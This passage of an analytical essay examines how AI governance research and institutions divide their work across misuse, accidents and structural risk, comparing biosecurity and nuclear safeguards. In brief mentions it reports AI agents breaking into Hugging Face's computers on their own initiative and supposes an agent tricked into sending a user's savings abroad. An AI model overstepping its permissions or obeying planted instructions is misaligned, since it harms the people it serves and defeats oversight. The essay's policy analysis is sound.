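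American investigators concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory who worked on anthrax vaccines. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax had come from. If the investigators were right, the attacker had proper training and legitimate access, so biosafety rules alone would not have stopped him.

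Biosafety and biosecurity can conflict even over the sign on a laboratory door. A biosafety officer wants the sign to name the organism inside, so that firefighters and cleaners know what they might encounter, but a biosecurity officer may object because the name would show a thief where to look.

### Biorisk management

In 2006, WHO guidance on laboratory biosecurity promoted "biorisk management", which covers accidents and deliberate misuse in a single system. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for it in 2019. A laboratory that follows this approach lists its dangerous materials, assesses how each could cause harm accidentally or deliberately, chooses precautions, and checks that they work.

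Supporters point out that many precautions serve both safety and security. An accurate inventory shows whether a sample has been lost or stolen, and limiting who can enter a room reduces both accidental infections and opportunities for theft. A small laboratory may also be unable to afford two separate systems.

Critics reply that the risk of theft depends on people's intentions, which a laboratory manager usually knows much less about than the police do. They add that a management standard can generate paperwork without changing what people do at the bench, and that security rules can be expensive for researchers. In a 2010 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues examined American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. The number of papers and researchers grew, but the funding behind each paper rose by a factor of roughly two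 to five. The laws may not fully explain that rise, because the government was also spending much more on these subjects, and extra money often brings diminishing returns.

Managing laboratories well also doesn't settle which experiments scientists should do or publish. In 2011, two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first recommended leaving out details that might help someone make a weapon, then changed its advice after seeing revised papers. Other scientists worried more that the virus would escape from a laboratory. The experiments raised fears of both misuse and an accident, and a decision about publication could address only the fear of misuse.

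Accidents at American government laboratories in 2014 increased the second concern. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. The government then paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. In 2022 the WHO published a framework that treated oversight of dual-use research as a third part of biorisk management, alongside biosafety and laboratory biosecurity.

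American policy has also moved towards joint oversight. In May 2024 the Biden administration combined its rules on research that others could misuse with its rules on making pathogens more dangerous. The combined policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. In the meantime, the order paused federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. The two administrations disagreed about how strict the rules should be, but both grouped experiments by how much harm they could do, accidentally or deliberately.

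Better evidence on whether biorisk management works would require comparing laboratories before and after they adopted it. That would be difficult because many countries don't publish reliable figures on laboratory accidents, and thefts are so rare that a laboratory with poor security could go decades without one.

The biological counterpart of nuclear safeguards is much weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans these weapons but has no permanent inspectors. The Soviet Union joined but secretly kept a large weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A biosafety expert might have prevented the leak, but ending the programme required a change in Soviet policy.

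### How far the comparison applies to AI

Separate kinds of work are easier to organise around nuclear material because it is physical, inspectors can usually count it, and most of it stays at known sites. A safeguards inspector and a security guard can therefore protect the same material without agreeing on much else. AI has no close equivalent. A model's weights are a file that someone can copy without removing the original, although the specialised chips used for training are easier to count.

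The contrast isn't absolute. Some planned reactors would use liquid fuel, and Williams and colleagues report that the measurement error could be larger than the amount inspectors must be able to detect. Pathogens are also hard to count, since a thief could take a tiny sample and grow more, and a pathogen's genetic sequence is information, like a model's weights. Biology is therefore probably the better guide to AI misuse, and its specialists have moved further towards joint management than nuclear specialists have.

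AI is also a general-purpose technology. Nearly everyone who works on nuclear safety or security has to understand nuclear facilities or radioactive material, so they have some knowledge in common. A person who studies AI's effect on wages may have no such knowledge in common with a person who studies AI and viruses. This makes AI governance easier to divide in some places than nuclear work was, but fewer people will notice connections between its parts by chance.

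AI accidents can also differ from nuclear accidents because a misaligned AI system can itself act as an adversary, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Kim and Khripunov wrote that nuclear safety workers face no "enemy" unless a human deliberately causes a failure. Specialists in AI accidents may therefore need many of the techniques that nuclear plants leave to their security staff, and a division that suits reactors could separate them from the people who have those techniques.

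Two cases can't show that separation caused the results. According to Kim and Khripunov, no terrorist attack had released radiation from a nuclear facility as of 2011. Specialised security staff may be part of the reason, but so may thick concrete walls or a shortage of capable terrorists. Fukushima doesn't show that separation fails either, because joint reviews of safety and security would not have stopped the tsunami.

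Comparing countries that combined the work with countries that didn't would be more informative, but still hard to interpret. After Fukushima, Japan created a new regulator that took over safety and security in 2012 and safeguards in 2013. It also introduced much stricter safety rules, and most of its reactors stayed shut for years. If Japan's plants are safer now, it would be very hard to tell how much of the improvement came from putting the three kinds of specialist in one organisation.

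## How has AI governance divided so far?

In 2020 Anderljung expected people in AI governance to define subfields over time, and they have. Most specialists work on a governance lever (a means of influencing AI development or use, such as liability or control of computing hardware), one jurisdiction's law, or one type of AI system. Subfields seldom follow the division between misuse, accidents and structural risk.

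### A survey from 2023

*Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) surveyed research on governing highly capable AI and sorted it by the researchers' aims. Some sought to clarify the problem, for instance by forecasting AI progress or studying how governments had handled earlier technologies. Others identified options by listing the companies, governments and standards bodies that could shape AI, and the levers each had. The rest proposed policies, such as licences for developers or a pause in development.

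Maas's long survey gives three ways to classify the problems AI poses for governance. One, which gets a single line, divides them into accidents, misuse and structure. Another has six headings, including ethical challenges, common goods and the disruption of governance itself. When listing threats in detail, Maas mainly separates direct catastrophes from indirect contributions to one. Misuse appears in both groups. A totalitarian regime that uses AI to stay in power forever is a direct catastrophe, while other malicious uses are indirect contributions, as are technology races.

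Maas estimated that the survey captured at best about 70% of the research, partly because much of the work was unpublished. Its headings also can't show who trained together or who reviewed whose papers, so it is a better guide to the literature than to the community. Still, a student who used it to choose a specialism in 2023 would probably have picked a topic such as computing hardware, Chinese policy or company safety practices rather than "misuse".

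### Technical AI governance

A year later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) described a specialism that the forum commenter's fallback definition, the "non-technical stuff", had left out. Technical AI governance means technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI. Its aim differs from that of AI safety. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests makes the model safer, while one who finds a way for outsiders to confirm that the company did this training helps them govern it.

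Reuel and colleagues arrange the open problems in a grid. One side has six things people need to be able to do: assess AI systems, get access to them, verify claims about them, secure them, turn policy goals into technical requirements, and monitor the industry. The other side has four targets, which are data, computing hardware, models and deployment. For example, checking where a company's chips are falls under verification and hardware, and letting outsiders study a model falls under access and models.

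The specialism divides by profession. Reuel and colleagues direct cryptographers, hardware engineers and statisticians to different problems, and none of the squares in their grid corresponds to a kind of risk. The same method can apply to several risks. For example, a way for auditors to test a model thoroughly without being able to copy it could be used to look for knowledge of nerve gas, a tendency to deceive users, or signs that the company had skipped tests to beat a rival.

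The paper's 33 authors come from several parts of the wider field. They include Anderljung, Sasha Luccioni and Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report. Roytburg and Miller cite Luccioni's TED talk on the dangers of AI as a sign of how open the quarrel between safety and ethics has become. Authorship committed only the two lead authors to everything in the paper, but people who disagree about which harms matter most can evidently agree on a list of useful tools.

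In July 2025 the specialism had its own workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main AI conferences. But many of the tools are still speculative, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that some would work against each other. For example, giving more people access to a model makes it harder to keep secure.

### The governance of AI agents

Other researchers specialise in a type of system. For *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) searched for scholarship on governing AI agents and initially found more than 3,000 papers. They excluded papers that weren't about AI governance, and those about physical machines such as cars and drones or other kinds of AI, which left 54. Only 21 of these had passed peer review, and 16 of those dated from 2025.

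The 21 papers come from law, computer science, engineering, political science and urban planning. Nearly all make conceptual or legal arguments or propose technical designs, and Raji and Bashir label just one as empirical. They left out everything that wasn't peer reviewed, which probably made the subject look smaller than it is. But the research does seem to be at an early stage, since researchers still disagree about what an agent is. In January 2026 Singapore's government published what Raji and Bashir believed was the world's only formal framework for governing agents, and acknowledged in it that there was no agreed definition.

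An agent can be involved in all three kinds of risk. For example, a thief might trick an agent that manages someone's savings into sending the money abroad. The agent might also misread an instruction and sell everything, or thousands of similar agents might sell at once and start a panic. A specialist in agents has reason to study all three, because the remedies depend on the same details, such as the agent's permissions and what records it keeps.

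### How the Institute for Law & AI divides its work

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has become large enough to need separate teams. Its staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and it received 6,089 fellowship applications, up from 638 the year before. The table lists the teams and workstreams in LawAI's *Research*.

| Team | Workstreams | Basis of the division |
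|---|---|---|
| US Law and Policy | Institutions and procedures; computing hardware; liability and insurance | Jurisdiction, then lever |
| EU Law | The EU's AI Act; Germany's new AI Safety and Security Institute | Jurisdiction |
| Legal Frontiers | AI agents and the rule of law; international regulatory institutions | Type of system, and international law |

Each workstream covers more than one kind of risk. The hardware researchers chose to study chips because chips are easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms, which makes controlling them a promising way to address many different harms. The liability researchers study what existing law and insurance would do well and where gaps would emerge. These questions apply to fraud victims and to patients given the wrong dose of a drug.

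Legal Frontiers has developed the idea of law-following AI, which is designed to refuse illegal actions. Such a system should refuse to help a user commit fraud, and it should not break into another company's computers on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The article that introduced the idea is one of the 21 in Raji and Bashir's review, so it belongs to both a legal specialism and the study of agents. One would expect this kind of overlap between subfields that still share outlets.

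Lawyers have more reason than most people to divide their work by jurisdiction, because a rule that applies in Texas may not apply in Germany. An institute of economists or engineers might divide its work differently.

### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller studied the best-documented division among people who worry about AI, the one between safety and ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial with 75 unrelated papers, 41% passed the safety filter and 56% passed the ethics filter, so they had a language model classify each paper by main topic from its title and abstract. This reduced 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

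Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper counted as pure safety only if it scored exactly 1 and as pure ethics only if it scored exactly 0, so one with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. They scored each author in the same way across all of that author's papers. They then drew a network linking co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

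In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, although 51% of the authors were mixed. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to the nearer side, though they don't describe this step. Someone with six safety papers and four ethics papers would then count as a safety researcher. The published percentages look as though mixed authors were left out, but the rate would then have been 100%, because a pure safety author has only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author has only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have written one together.

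The method also pushes co-authors towards the same side, because the keywords of the papers they share help determine both their labels. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling breaks the connection between labels and shared papers, so the test can't correct for this effect.

Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers carry over 85% of the links between safety and ethics, but the table behind this claim covers authors, not papers. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and the 5% of authors with the most collaborators accounted for 88.1% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. The concentration therefore has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics, and arises because a few very well-connected people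 hold the whole network together.

The distances between safety and ethics researchers are also smaller than the word "schism" suggests. Chains of five links or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, 23.6% of pairs within safety, and 15.0% of pairs within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

Only 609 of the 6,442 papers in the study, or 9.5%, used keywords from both lists. This figure is the study's simplest and probably its most reliable. It supports the view that safety and ethics researchers write about different things, or at least use different words.

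Whatever its size, this divide is not the division into misuse, accidents and structural risk. Both keyword lists contain all three.

| Kind of risk | Examples from the safety list | Examples from the ethics list |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI misuse, AI weaponization | Deepfakes, disinformation |
| Accident | Loss of control, reward hacking | Data bias, algorithmic bias |
| Structural | AI arms race, race to the bottom | Job automation, economic displacement |

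The ethics list includes the term "AI governance", so a paper on verifying an arms treaty could count as partly ethics just because its author used the name of the field.

### The renamed institutes

Government institutes come closer to dividing their work by kind of risk. The Independent reported that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted the AI Safety Institute he founded in 2023 to explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

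But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, so the government may have been changing the name to match the work.

In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said that his department would deal with bias. The institute would still cover accidents, because risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The renaming therefore separated security from some social harms but kept misuse and misaligned AI together.

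The UK government broke up Kyle's former department in July 2026. According to its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, while online safety and disinformation went to the department for culture and media. It is unclear from the fact sheet who took over the work on bias. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought the old department had made sense because it brought related policy areas together.

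The three kinds of risk are easier to recognise within the AI Security Institute. Its Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, has one sub-team for alignment and another for misuse. According to the institute, its Societal Resilience team studies what happens as AI spreads, including how some tools undermine learning in schools and how AI agents could destabilise financial services. The institute has also kept funding outside research on how to stop misaligned systems from doing harm, through a programme described in its *Our priority research areas*.

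But even these teams don't keep strictly to one kind of risk. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published a method for evaluating how AI helps people commit fraud and cybercrime. Those are plainly misuse, but the institute's blog lists the method under Societal Resilience. The institute also defines the risks from autonomous systems to include misuse that escalates out of control, and it treats human influence as a separate area, perhaps because manipulation fits several categories. The teams share an employer and a mission, so they are closer to subfields than to fields.

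In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to compare American AI with that of foreign rivals. The department thus treated international competition mainly as a contest to win, although competition is also one of the main sources of structural risk. LawAI puts the centre's annual budget at roughly $10 million, which leaves little money for separate teams.

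### Three proposals for one American regulator

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, the most capable models. Each would create a single regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

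The proposals differ in how much power they would give the regulator. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people.

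The SAFE AI Act would therefore give one regulator tools against all three kinds of risk. Evaluators could check whether a model would help a terrorist, liability would make developers pay for some accidents, and a limit on the growth of capabilities could relieve the pressure to race. All three proposals separate the most capable models from everything else. This resembles the idea of treating the development of general-purpose models as its own sector and leaving hospitals and banks to their existing regulators.

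A single regulator wouldn't settle how researchers should organise themselves, and it might employ separate teams, as the British institute does. But it would need many people who know how to evaluate models, and for now those people learn this partly in technical AI governance.

### What federal documents cover

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI, including laws, bills and executive orders, whose latest major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model scored every document on 24 risks and 14 sectors. A risk got 1 if the document didn't mention it, 2 if the document mentioned it briefly, and 3 if the document clearly described measures against it. Hung and colleagues then compared the results with those of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*,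 in which 272 experts had rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk.

Hung and colleagues measure each gap by converting experts' rating of a sector's vulnerability to a risk to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracting the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, which scores close to 1, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is about 0.8. They combine each sector's gaps for all 24 risks, giving extra weight to large ones. Finance had the largest combined gap of any sector. When they also accounted for how much detail the documents gave, finance and health care had the largest gaps.

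These gaps are weaker evidence of neglect than they look. The collection leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, and banks and hospitals are already subject to many such laws. The method also makes most gaps positive, because experts rated nearly every sector at least moderately vulnerable and few documents mention many sectors. Narrow bills and failed proposals count as much as major executive orders and laws. The project that supplied the scores compared language models with human reviewers on only six documents before classifying the whole collection.

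The counts for individual risks are more useful for comparing misuse, accidents and structural risk. Hung and colleagues don't use those three categories, so the left column of the table is only one way to sort their topics.

| Kind of risk | Topic | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 (39% of mentions) |
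| Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 (43%) |
| Accident | Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 (27%) |
| Accident | AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 (26%) |
| Structural | Competition that encourages unsafe releases | 251 | 41 (16%) |
| Structural | Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 (19%) |
| Structural | Concentration of power | 21 | 1 (5%) |

Some structural risks are mentioned as often as other risks, or more often. Competition is the fourth most commonly mentioned of the 24 risks, far ahead of fraud, and AI that pursues its own goals appears about as rarely as inequality. But documents that mention structural risks are less likely to describe what anyone should do about them. Of the 308 mentions of structural risks, 49 (16%) come with detailed measures, compared with 40% for misuse and 27% for accidents.

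### Did division cause the difference?

Hung and colleagues suggest other reasons why officials write so little about inequality and concentrated power. Both issues involve disputes over who should get what, affect many groups, and are hard to agree on. Some of the missing measures may also be in tax, labour or competition law, which the collection mostly leaves out.

Urgency is another possible reason. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, ranks misuse, threats to reliable information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns because they are already doing considerable harm. It says structural effects on employment and education build up gradually, which leaves more time to monitor and adjust. Officials who accepted that ranking would write detailed rules on fraud first,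 regardless of how researchers had organised themselves.

The same publication illustrates how people can classify problems by risk but organise the response differently. Its experts sort the dangers into five groups, including one for misuse and one for structural risks, but they assess the readiness of 24 countries by functions such as evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, a gap that would matter for both misuse and accidents.

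Division could still be part of the explanation. Google DeepMind's researchers left structural risks out of their technical plan because a developer can do less about them, and if every organisation made a similar choice, nobody would work out the remedies. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if few people specialise in the concentration of power because few institutions will pay for the work.

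Researchers could use the changes in Britain to test the effects of division. They could count what the institute published on bias and other social harms between its founding and its renaming, then check whether Kyle's department produced at least as much over the same length of time afterwards. If the total fell, and nothing similar happened in countries that kept the subjects together, division would be a plausible cause. Disinformation policy moved to another department in 2026, but the institute still studies how AI can influence people, so researchers could also compare how often its staff worked with the officials responsible for disinformation before and after the move.

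The American documents alone can't show that a division among researchers caused the thin treatment of structural risk. The same Congress considers bills on fraud, model testing and wages, and its members don't belong to separate research communities. Establishing the link would require tracing which experts the drafters consulted, and finding that specialists in structural risk had useful measures to offer but no way to reach the drafters.
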